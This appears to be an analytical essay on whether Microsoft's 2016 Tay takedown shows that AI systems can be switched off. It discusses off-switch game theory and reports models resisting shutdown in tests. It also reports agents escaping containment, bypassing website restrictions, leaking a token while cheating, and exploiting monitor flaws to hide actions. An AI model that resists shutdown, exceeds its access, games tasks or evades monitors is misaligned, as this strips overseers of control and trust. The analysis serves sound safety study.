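The events of March 2016 support the first four premises fairly well. Whether users taught Tay the abuse or dictated it doesn't matter here, because Microsoft wanted the posts to stop. The company told Digital Trends that it "became aware" of the abuse within Tay's first 24 hours, which could mean any time before the takedown. Digital Trends also reported that Microsoft had been rapidly deleting bad tweets before it turned the bot off, so staff had probably noticed the problem before the takedown. Nobody has reported that Tay obstructed the takedown. Microsoft failed to keep Tay off, because the bot accidentally went back online six days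 later, but that run also ended quickly.

One or two successful shutdowns are weak evidence that the next one will succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from few trials, puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. One success in one trial gives 2/3, and counting 30 March as a second success gives 3/4. A one-in-four chance of failure is too high for an emergency stop, and even that figure assumes that the next system is of the same kind as Tay. The argument therefore needs a better reason to expect success next time, and the fifth premise provides one.

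### Control of servers and accounts

A program does nothing unless a computer runs it. Microsoft ran Tay, and Tay reached the public only through its accounts on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft could have ended the program, cut the power or network connection to the computers running it, or withdrawn its access to the accounts. It could have taken any of these steps without knowing what had gone wrong, and looked for the fault later.

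Several experts made this argument in September 2026 without relying on Tay. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff switch is probably trivial to make. "You literally unplug a cable," he said. He thought such local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, similarly said in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that whoever deploys an AI agent, a program that can act on its own, can stop it by denying it computing power. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, called an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system entirely under its operator's control. Tay fits that description closely. All three experts expected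 AI that has spread beyond its operator's machines to be much harder to stop, so their comments support the fifth premise only for AI that still runs solely on those machines.

Engineers could also build a system to stop by default. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if none came. With Tay, Microsoft had to notice the trouble and then act. If Tay had needed hourly approval from someone who had just read a sample of its tweets, it would probably have gone offline much earlier in the evening. Nitzberg said that a single switch for AI was still more "an aspiration than a reality".

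People who control the machines can switch off the program, and this would be true without Tay. Tay tested that control under real conditions, where even simple procedures can fail because nobody has the right password or the one manager who can approve them is asleep. Microsoft stopped Tay late in the evening, during a public embarrassment, when the chatbot's behaviour had surprised the company. This is modest evidence that an operator can use its control in practice.

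### Who has used Tay this way

Few writers, if any, have made this argument explicitly. The philosopher Luciano Floridi comes close in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), where he uses Tay to answer people who fear ultraintelligent machines. He points out that Microsoft had to remove the chatbot after only 16 hours, and adds, "This is the state of AI today." But he finds Tay reassuring because it was stupid. He writes that it "worked no better than kitchen paper" because it soaked up whatever nasty messages people sent it. He does not argue that the takedown showed Microsoft was in control.

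Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, repeated the example and extended it to "any realistically foreseeable future". That forecast now looks wrong. By September 2026, according to RTL Today, Anthropic reported that its chatbot Claude led more than a quarter of the company's research and development work. The argument that whoever controls the servers can switch off the AI is stronger than Floridi's, because it doesn't require AI to stay stupid. Its defenders still have to answer the objection that a more capable system might resist being switched off.

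*What can we learn from Microsoft's Tay* is a discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum where people often debate the risks of AI. The person who started it asked whether the Tay episode held a lesson for the control problem, the problem of keeping very capable AI under human control. Nobody replied that the shutdown was reassuring. One commenter thought the episode revealed little about the control problem "that we didn't already know".

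Another commenter imagined painting a Chinese flag on a wolverine and poking it with a stick. The wolverine would bite, but that wouldn't show that biting is the main danger of provoking the Chinese army. The commenter was mocking people who drew alarming lessons from Tay, but the comparison applies equally to reassuring lessons, since caging the wolverine wouldn't prove that anyone could contain the army.

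One participant in the discussion argued for a third view, that failures of simple AI are informative because the people who develop, promote and fund it are comparable to those who would build something far more powerful. If so, the takedown is fairly encouraging evidence about companies, because Microsoft withdrew a heavily publicised product the day after launching it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar comparison in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was behaving strangely and a Change.org petition called for its removal. In *The rise and fall of Microsoft’s new Bing*, he recalled that Tay had lasted 16 hours and Galactica, a language model from Meta, three days, and wondered how long Bing would last. He assumed that a company can withdraw a chatbot. Microsoft kept the Bing chatbot running, so Tay is better evidence that the company could stop a chatbot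 than that it would choose to. Vermeer told Hall that companies have poor incentives to use a kill switch even when they have one, because they lose money and ground to competitors when they shut a system down. Tay was a free experiment, and Microsoft had little to lose by ending it.

Most writers draw other lessons from Tay. Scherer's essay for the Future of Life Institute (2016) is about who should be responsible for a machine's behaviour, although the institute exists partly because of worries about losing control of AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Fortune that Tay was "one of the catalyzing events" that made the company work on avoiding similar mistakes. The online school SuperHi calls Tay a classic example of "unintended negative consequences" and says it lasted 16 hours before Microsoft "had to shut it down".

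Floridi used nearly the same words, writing that Microsoft "had to remove it". In sentences like these, the shutdown shows how badly the launch went. Someone using Tay as a switch-off example would emphasise that Microsoft was able to stop it. On this evidence, Tay is a standard example of abuse and bad design, but not the standard example of switching off an AI.

Politicians and companies also discuss switching off AI without referring to Tay. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September 2026. In the US Congress, a bipartisan bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee when Hall wrote about it that month. Such a law would have little point if every developer already reliably had that ability.

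PCWPlus' *A Microsoft azt állítja, hogy az ő AI-modelljei soha nem fogják megtagadni* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a new Microsoft code of conduct under which the company's AI systems must never resist human interruption, correction or shutdown. In 2016 Microsoft relied on its control of Tay's servers and accounts, but the new code also governs how the AI itself behaves.

### Why the case suits the argument

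Tay is still a convenient example. It had a single operator, so no other company had to agree to the takedown. Its run had a clear start and end, whereas a company may adjust a harmful recommendation program for years and never withdraw it. Tay misbehaved in public, so outsiders could see that the replies had stopped. The whole episode took place within a day, and a writer can summarize it in two sentences.

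These advantages are also reasons for caution. An example this easy to tell is unlikely to be typical, because a case where an operator hesitated for months over a system that thousands of businesses used would make a much worse anecdote. Microsoft also never disclosed what its staff did to take Tay offline, how many people had to approve it or whether the first attempt worked.

Microsoft may not have shut down the whole program. Tay posted a farewell before it went quiet, which suggests an orderly stop, and the next day its account was still sending automatic replies to private messages. Staff may have switched off the part that held conversations and left something simpler running. That would have stopped the insults as well as a full shutdown. But "Microsoft pulled the plug" may be a poor description, and the case is stronger evidence about disabling what a system does than about cutting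 its power.

### Incident 6 and the classroom

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* summarises the Tay case in one sentence, which mentions that Microsoft removed the chatbot within 24 hours. It also collects 28 reports published between 2016 and 2020, only two of which mention the removal in their headlines. CBS News wrote that the company had shut Tay down "after it turned into a Nazi", and The Telegraph's headline was similar. The other headlines are about trolls, apologies, bias, bad design and the worst technology of the year.

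The database also sorts incidents by type of risk. A program using a scheme from MIT classified Tay as "exposure to toxic content", within the domain of discrimination and toxicity, rather than under the scheme's separate domain for failures of AI safety. Someone searching the database for cases of operators losing or regaining control of an AI could therefore easily miss Tay.

Teachers still use the case. *A.I. & Trust* (2025), published by Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, spends several pages on Tay for classroom discussion, covering both the original takedown and the second one after the accidental return. Its seven discussion questions, however, are about trust. Students consider whether they can trust developers, governments and other users, and whether the US government should regulate AI more after President Trump's July 2025 plan to remove rules. The last question is whether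 to suspend all AI development until somebody knows how to make AI trustworthy, but none of the seven is about whether an operator can stop a particular system.

### Was the takedown a success if control had failed?

One classification in the AI Incident Database seems to contradict the switch-off argument. The scheme, labelled CSETv0 after the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, divides AI failures into three types, and the entry for Tay lists all three. In a specification failure, the system's behaviour doesn't match what its designer or operator really wanted. In a robustness failure, the system operates unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it is operating.

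The takedown can be called a success even if Microsoft could not control Tay, because the two judgements are about different parts of the evening. If a warehouse burns for three hours because nobody is watching the alarm, and the fire brigade then puts the fire out in a minute, an inspector could report both that the monitoring failed and that the hoses worked.

The delay in switching Tay off was harmful. The damage done before a switch-off depends on how long the operator takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry it out. Tay signed off 169 minutes after Zoë Quinn's public complaint. At its average rate of 100 tweets a minute, it would have posted about 17,000 tweets in that time, though most of them were probably harmless. Carrying out the shutdown seems to have been quick, so nearly all of the delay must have come from noticing and deciding, which a better switch would not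 have made faster.

The classification may also refer to control short of a shutdown. Microsoft was deleting tweets before it took Tay offline, and Ethics Unwrapped observes that this "did not suffice". If the only milder measures were deletion and perhaps some editing, Microsoft could either leave Tay running and clean up after it or shut it down. That would be a real failure of control, but it would not be evidence that Microsoft couldn't stop Tay.

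The entry doesn't explain why it lists an assurance failure. It also labels Tay's autonomy "medium", which the scheme defines as a human overseeing the action that results from the system's decision. Tay posted so fast that staff are unlikely to have overseen each reply, so the label probably should have been "high". The assurance label is easier to defend, since Tay went on posting abuse for hours, but the definition is about operators who could not monitor a system adequately. Microsoft could have monitored Tay adequately by having one person read a sample of the tweets, but apparently didn't monitor it well enough.

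The classification therefore does not refute the switch-off argument, but it shows that the argument's weakest premise is that the operator notices the problem. Microsoft did notice, but too late to prevent most of the harm. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is useless to companies that have not decided in advance how to respond when something goes wrong. He and Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, both said better monitoring is key to catching incidents early.

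## The reply that Tay had no reason or means to resist

Tay did nothing to make the takedown harder, and the switch-off argument uses this as a premise. One reply is that Tay had no reason or means to resist, so the takedown shows nothing about systems that have both. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had both published versions of the reasoning behind this reply by 2012, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a short one in June 2016, three months after the takedown.

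### Staying in operation as an instrumental goal

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as when people buy train tickets to get somewhere. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell argue that staying in operation is an instrumental goal for most systems that have goals.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot chooses actions by how well they serve its goal, it will rank being switched off very low, because it could then play no more chess. It will therefore act to prevent a switch-off, even though nobody programmed it to fear anything. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), he used the same robot to answer roboticists who reassure nervous onlookers by saying, "We can always unplug it!"

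Bostrom (2012) stated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain aims because those aims would help with a wide range of final goals and situations. Survival is one of these aims, but only for an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future". The agent does not need to value survival for its own sake. Bostrom also thought that software, which can copy itself, might have little reason to protect any particular copy.

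In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't do this if it is "dead", so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch. He criticizes people who propose just switching such machines off, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

Suppose a program scores 1 if it completes a task and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 0.3 probability that its operator will switch it off first. The program can prevent the switch-off, but doing so lowers its score by 0.05, perhaps because it takes time. If it allows the switch-off, its expected score is 0.7 × 1 = 0.70. If it prevents it, its score is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A program that picks the option with the higher expected score will therefore prevent the switch-off, whether its task is to fetch coffee or to win at chess. It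 would do the same for any reduction smaller than 0.3.

### What Tay lacked

A system can resist in this way only if it pursues a goal over time, has information that someone may switch it off, and can act to affect whether that happens. The program in the example meets all three conditions. If it had no lasting goal, it would lose nothing by stopping. It would have no reason to give up 0.05 to prevent a shutdown it had no information about, and it could not choose the option worth 0.95 if it had no way to act.

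Nothing known about Tay suggests that it pursued a goal over time. If it worked like XiaoIce, it ranked possible replies to a message, posted one, and did nothing more until another message came. Microsoft may well have wanted Tay to have long conversations, but that does not mean Tay planned for future ones.

There is also no evidence that Tay knew it could be switched off. As far as is known, it had no information about Microsoft's servers or the staff's intentions. It could probably have produced a sentence about a shutdown, because people write such sentences and Tay reused what people wrote. But it could have done so without understanding the sentence, as it did when it wrote about the Holocaust.

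Tay is known to have posted text and captioned pictures. Nobody has reported that it had access to the servers it ran on or to its account settings. Text can sometimes influence the people who are able to shut a program down, but Tay would have had to choose its words for that purpose. A program that selects the reply that best fits a message does not do this.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises a related objection to Omohundro, that a program's goal has meaning only within the options its designers gave it to search. A chess program searches chess moves, so it cannot act outside the game to protect itself. This is convincing for an ordinary chess program and for Tay, whose options were replies. It is less convincing for an AI agent that can run commands on a computer.

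Microsoft never published Tay's code, so some of this is inference. But a hidden wish to stay online would not help explain anything in the record, including Tay's return, which happened because Microsoft accidentally reactivated it during testing.

Tay's last tweet, about needing sleep, is not evidence that it wanted to stop or to continue. eWeek attributed the tweet to the company rather than the chatbot, and an employee may well have written it, since it matched the banner on Tay's website. If the program produced it, it was still playing a character. Fortune (2016) reported that when a user asked on launch day who had created Tay, it replied that a team of scientists in a Microsoft lab were "what u would call my parents". A final tweet begging Microsoft for another hour would have been just as uninformative. Bostrom had warned against this kind of mistake in 2012, giving Eliza as an example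 of a very simple program that people credit with a mind.

Tay's failure to resist is therefore weak evidence about other systems. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. Tay's shutdown would almost certainly have met no resistance whether or not capable systems with lasting goals generally resist being switched off, so it gives no reason to change one's mind about such systems.

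### The LessWrong exchange

In the 2016 LessWrong discussion *What can we learn from Microsoft's Tay*, several people took roughly the view that Tay had no reason or means to resist. One commenter wrote that Tay had nothing "that could reasonably be called goals pertaining to the world", and so was not even a hostile AI of less than human intelligence. The commenter argued that research on keeping superintelligent AI friendly concerns systems that would understand the world and know what a Nazi is, so Tay's failure taught little about them.

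Another commenter questioned whether a superintelligent AI would need correct ideas about the world, since scientists have often done productive work with wrong ones. The first commenter replied that useful models of reality tend to be accurate. Neither disputed that Tay had little or no understanding.

One participant raised the best objection, comparing the people behind Tay with those who would develop far more powerful AI. The first commenter called this "a very good point" but hoped that developers would put much more effort into the safety of such a system than Microsoft had put into a Twitter bot. Another participant suggested that Tay could serve as a cautionary example. Participants also disagreed about who at Microsoft had foreseen the trouble. One was sure that the engineers had, and found it unsettling that managers apparently had not. Others doubted that anyone had.

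Both sides can be right, because one was talking about machines and the other about organisations. Tay is mixed evidence about organisations, because Microsoft withdrew it within a day but only after hours of public abuse. A company that slow would do worse against a system that concealed what it was doing. But Tay is a single case, and developers have had ten years to learn from it.

### The off-switch game

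A system that has a lasting goal, knows about the switch and can affect it will not necessarily resist, because its goal may give it a reason to leave the switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines this possibility with a simple model of a robot and a human.

The robot is considering an action. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure whether the action is good.

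Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | Result if the action is good (0.6) | Result if the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to preserve the off switch, even when it is fairly confident. If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.95, acting at once yields 8.5 and waiting yields 9.5.

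For the result to hold, the robot must have the human's interests as its own aim and be uncertain about what serves them. The human must know at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good and choose accordingly, and asking must carry no penalty. The game has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that with another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

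Human error can make waiting the worse choice. Suppose the human chooses wrongly one time in five. In the original example, waiting is then worth 3.2, which is still better than acting or stopping. In the example with the more confident robot, the value of waiting falls to 7.4, below the 8.5 the robot gets by bypassing the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child a big red off switch.

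Later work supports the conclusion that a confident machine is more dangerous than an uncertain one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But a robot made as uncertain as possible would keep asking for permission, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that it would be too inefficient to be useful.

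The assumption about knowledge is doubtful for very capable systems, which may know much that their operators don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI helps a person delete files. The person knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which one the deletion code suits. The wrong code does little harm on the new system but crashes the old one. If the AI always asks before running the code, the person's best policy is to agree on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an AI with exactly the same aims as a perfectly rational person can do better by sometimes acting without asking.

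The assumption of a shared aim is the hardest to satisfy. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), getting an AI to try to serve a human's interests is "a difficult open problem". The off-switch game still shows that a capable system need not resist shutdown, which is a real objection to the stronger versions of Omohundro's argument. But Tay is not evidence that such systems will cooperate. As far as anyone knows, Tay made no decision, so it did not defer to Microsoft out of uncertainty about what the company wanted.

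### Would present systems resist?

Some philosophers doubt that Omohundro and Bostrom's reasoning predicts much about real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can have many goals at once, and that survival may help with one and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. He gives the example of his dog, who wants to eat disgusting things off the pavement but drops them when told to. Similarly, an AI that would prefer to keep running might still stop on request.

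In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the idea with decision theory and found partial support for it. Even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* raises a more general difficulty, arguing that nobody can predict bad outcomes from an AI without assuming something about how it selects its plans. The paper adds that this does not make advanced AI safe.

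In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says he thinks people expect machines to cling to life because evolution made people that way. No chess program resists when somebody closes it one move before checkmate, and Boudry considers today's language models just as indifferent to being shut down. He proposes that designers give AI systems goals that apply only while they are running, and perhaps a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero.

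In the earlier example, such a rule would cut the value of avoiding the switch-off from 0.95 to −0.05, so the program would do better to allow it. But the rule works only if someone detects the resistance. If the chance of detection were below 25 percent, the program would still do better to avoid the switch-off. The rule also assumes that designers can give a system exactly the goal they intend.

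Boudry's claim that present models are completely indifferent is too strong. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some models interfered with their own shutdown or carried on after a request to stop, at rates that varied widely between models and settings. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven models complied every time. Thorstad, writing before that paper appeared, thought the evidence was far too limited to show that AI systems would resist when the result would be a catastrophe. That is a fair limit on what such tests can establish, but they do show that it is no longer safe to assume a model will be as completely passive as Tay was.

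Sceptics have another answer that does not depend on what an AI might want. Present models mostly run on machines that their operators control, as Tay did, and an operator can cut the power whether or not the model cooperates. This control also gives a model less reason to resist. If a model values staying on at 1, loses 0.05 by attempting to resist, and has a 0.3 probability of being switched off, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than one in six. A model with no way to affect its servers would have a much lower chance than that, although it might misjudge its chances and try anyway.

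This answer is stronger than an appeal to Tay's good behaviour, because it would still apply if Tay had tried to stay online. But it depends on how much control the operator has. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

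## Whether the conditions that made Tay easy to stop still hold

An operator needs more than control of the servers. It also has to find out that something is wrong, be willing to stop the system, and be the only one running it. Six conditions make a switch-off easier:

1. The fault is visible.
2. One operator controls the system.
3. No copies run elsewhere.
4. Few people depend on the system.
5. Stopping it costs little.
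6. Once stopped, it stays stopped.

Tay met every condition except the last. It posted its abuse in public, where Microsoft's staff could see it, even if they were slow to act. Microsoft ran the program itself and never released it, and there is no sign that anyone else had a copy. Tay's users had known it for less than a day and paid nothing for it, so when it was taken down they lost some entertainment and Microsoft lost some publicity. But six days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online.

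### Grok in July 2025

The closest later parallel is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that in some cases nobody had prompted it to mention the Nazis.

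Late on Friday night, xAI apologised and blamed an update made at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The update had added old instructions that developers should no longer have been using. These told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and keep things engaging, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. If a user posted a bitter remark about Jews, a program following these instructions would tend to reply in a similar tone. xAI identified the lines responsible by removing parts of the instructions and testing the effect.

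On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which drew attention to the users, as Microsoft's first statements about Tay had done. Two days later xAI instead blamed its own code and published the faulty lines, the time of the update and how long it had been live. Microsoft has never disclosed comparable details about Tay.

According to xAI, the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled Grok on X. Tay's whole run happened to last about 16 hours too, but Grok's figure covers only one faulty version of an existing chatbot. The 16 hours ended at 3 pm Pacific time on Tuesday. xAI wrote that it had noticed bad replies that morning and begun investigating immediately. If it meant the morning in California, Grok stayed on for at least three hours after xAI noticed the problem. Tay stayed on for 169 minutes after Zoë Quinn's public complaint.

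xAI did not shut down all of Grok. It froze the chatbot's account on X, but people could still talk to Grok privately, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported. There was some reason for this, since the faulty instructions concerned how Grok interpreted posts on X. Deleting the offensive posts took longer than stopping new ones. At 6:08 pm Pacific time, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quoted a statement that xAI was still "actively working" on it.

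Grok was posting on X again by the time Engadget covered the apology. Some users complained that xAI had lobotomised it and called for the return of "MechaHitler", much as Tay's fans had protested under #JusticeForTay.

xAI was in a stronger position to stop its chatbot than Microsoft had been. Everyone could see the posts, and xAI had bought X in March 2025, so one company controlled both the chatbot and the network it posted on. xAI had published the parameters of an early version of Grok in 2024, but not those of the version then on X, so as far as anyone knows there were no outside copies of the faulty system.

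More people relied on Grok than on Tay, because X users often asked it whether a post was true. xAI also sold subscriptions to it and was about to launch a new version, Grok 4. Shutting Grok down completely that week would have been expensive, but pausing its public replies was not. Microsoft permanently withdrew all of Tay, an experiment (apart from the accident), while xAI briefly stopped part of a commercial product. Two cases can't establish a rule, but we would expect companies that weigh the cost of stopping to behave like this.

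### Faults that outsiders don't see

Tay and Grok posted in public, so strangers saw their faults and reported them. Many AI systems in 2026 are agents that work out of public view, and their faults can stay hidden for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

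BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had since reviewed its models' activity more broadly and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of security tests and found three past cases in which its Claude models had got out of a test environment with a misconfigured network. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing news site 千龙网, reported that two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

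Operators therefore have to search for faults that no outsider will report. OpenAI uses software to read the reasoning its models write before they act, and to watch their internal states for anything suspicious. An automated investigator then examines the case and can page staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

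Even expensive monitoring has gaps. The research groups METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal system and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but BNN Bloomberg noted that the two groups had not verified the fixes. For systems still in one company's hands, visibility is probably the condition that has weakened most since 2016.

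### From the order to the halt

OpenAI can now stop a model quickly once somebody has decided to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains its most advanced models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one of the company's tools for this, a central system for research work, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

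*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a long Japanese summary from 日本時事新聞, gives the details. The delay comes from caching, or storing a result briefly to avoid computing it again. Computers running a model check whether it has permission to continue, and they may rely on a stored answer for some seconds after the permission has ended. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop command into a program. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models' output stops too.

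At its average rate, Tay would have posted about 58 more tweets in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order to shut down, and most of the delay in stopping Tay came before that.

OpenAI had a similar delay on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, so it continued until staff shut it down manually, roughly 150 minutes after the alert.

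Even with automatic alerts and an automatic stop, OpenAI therefore took not much less time to switch its agent off after the warning than the 169 minutes in Tay's case. The comparison is rough because nobody outside Microsoft knows when its staff first noticed the abuse, and because OpenAI's agent was doing far less visible damage than Tay. Still, the incident is good evidence that a company's shutdown mechanism can fail when it is needed.

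Two days before the incident, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had ordered state officials to pursue a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. The checks may prove more useful than the requirement to have a switch.

OpenAI's 35-second figure applies to its research systems. Stan, drawing on a Bloomberg report, says that products on sale may be harder to stop, because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of those centres. Engineers design these services to keep working when one site fails, so cutting the power to one building would not stop them. The company can still withdraw a model through software if its commands reach every site.

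Stopping an agent also doesn't reverse what it has already done. Microsoft could delete Tay's tweets but not other people's screenshots, and an agent can leave worse things behind. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI model published a researcher's access token, which works like a password, in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. Halting the model would not make the token secret again, so someone would have to find and cancel it.

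### Copies that nobody can recall

Microsoft could stop Tay everywhere at once because it ran the only known copy. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the model's numerical parameters, so anyone can run a copy.

An early example is GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos, released in June 2022. He made it by further training GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on more than three years of posts from /pol/, the 4chan board whose users had set out to corrupt Tay. He had the model post on the board through automated accounts, which wrote thousands of messages before he stopped them. He also put its parameters on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. AI researchers objected, and Hugging Face soon blocked further downloads.

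Kilcher could stop his own bots as easily as Microsoft stopped Tay. Hugging Face had much less control over the model, because it could close its download page but could not delete the copies people already had or stop them from sharing those copies. GPT-J and a large collection of /pol/ posts were also public, so someone with enough computing power could have built a similar model without a copy.

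Recalling every copy of a model is nearly hopeless once there are many. Suppose 1,000 people have the files and each has a 99 percent chance of deleting them on request (both figures are invented). The chance that all 1,000 do is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. Blocking downloads still has some value, because it keeps the model from people who are merely curious and won't search for it elsewhere.

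The open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4chan. The best come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest closed models. A full-sized one needs expensive hardware, so cloud companies could keep a dangerous model away from many people by refusing to run it. But smaller models run on an ordinary computer, so cloud companies can't stop people from using them there.

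Anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model has the same control over it that Microsoft had over Tay, so it is misleading to say simply that these models can't be switched off. A hospital with its own copy can stop it at any time without asking anyone. But the developer can't stop the hospital's copy, and neither of them can stop a copy that belongs to a criminal.

A closed model might also leave behind instructions that spread to other AI agents. In September 2026, according to 千龙网, OpenAI described instructions that make an agent copy them into its output, so that other agents that read the output copy them too. OpenAI produced these instructions in simulations and saw no real-world effect. If such instructions ever spread among agents in use, stopping the first agent would not stop the others.

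A chatbot called Tay later appeared on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, with the original's profile picture. This does not show that a copy of Microsoft's program survived the takedown, because anyone can reuse a name and a picture, and there is no evidence that Gab had Microsoft's code.

### What a stop would cost now

Probably few people relied on Tay for anything practical. By October 2025, 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, which is about $55 million a day, or $2.3 million an hour. A short shutdown would cost OpenAI less than this at first, because not all subscribers would cancel immediately, but a long one could cost more if customers moved to a competitor.

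Demand for computing capacity still exceeded supply in September 2026. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it needed the capacity for existing subscribers.

When stopping a service is expensive, its operator has a reason to wait for better evidence. Suppose that stopping a service for an hour costs $2.3 million, and that leaving it on would do $20 million of harm if a reported fault is real. Stopping is worth it only if the report has more than an 11.5 percent chance of being right ($2.3 million ÷ $20 million). This calculation leaves out the harm to users, such as a clinic that can no longer write up its patients' notes. Stopping Tay cost almost nothing, so even a faint suspicion should have been enough to justify it.

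OpenAI has nevertheless been willing to stop some of its work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, although it did not announce the pause until 25 September. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. This was its second pause in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported, and the company expects to "hit pause" again.

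These pauses are better evidence than Tay that a company will stop something valuable. But the September pause applied only to internal research and development. 千龙网 pointed out that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers, which people were already paying for, kept running. The lost research time may cost OpenAI future income, but the company has not shown that it would take ChatGPT offline for eleven days.

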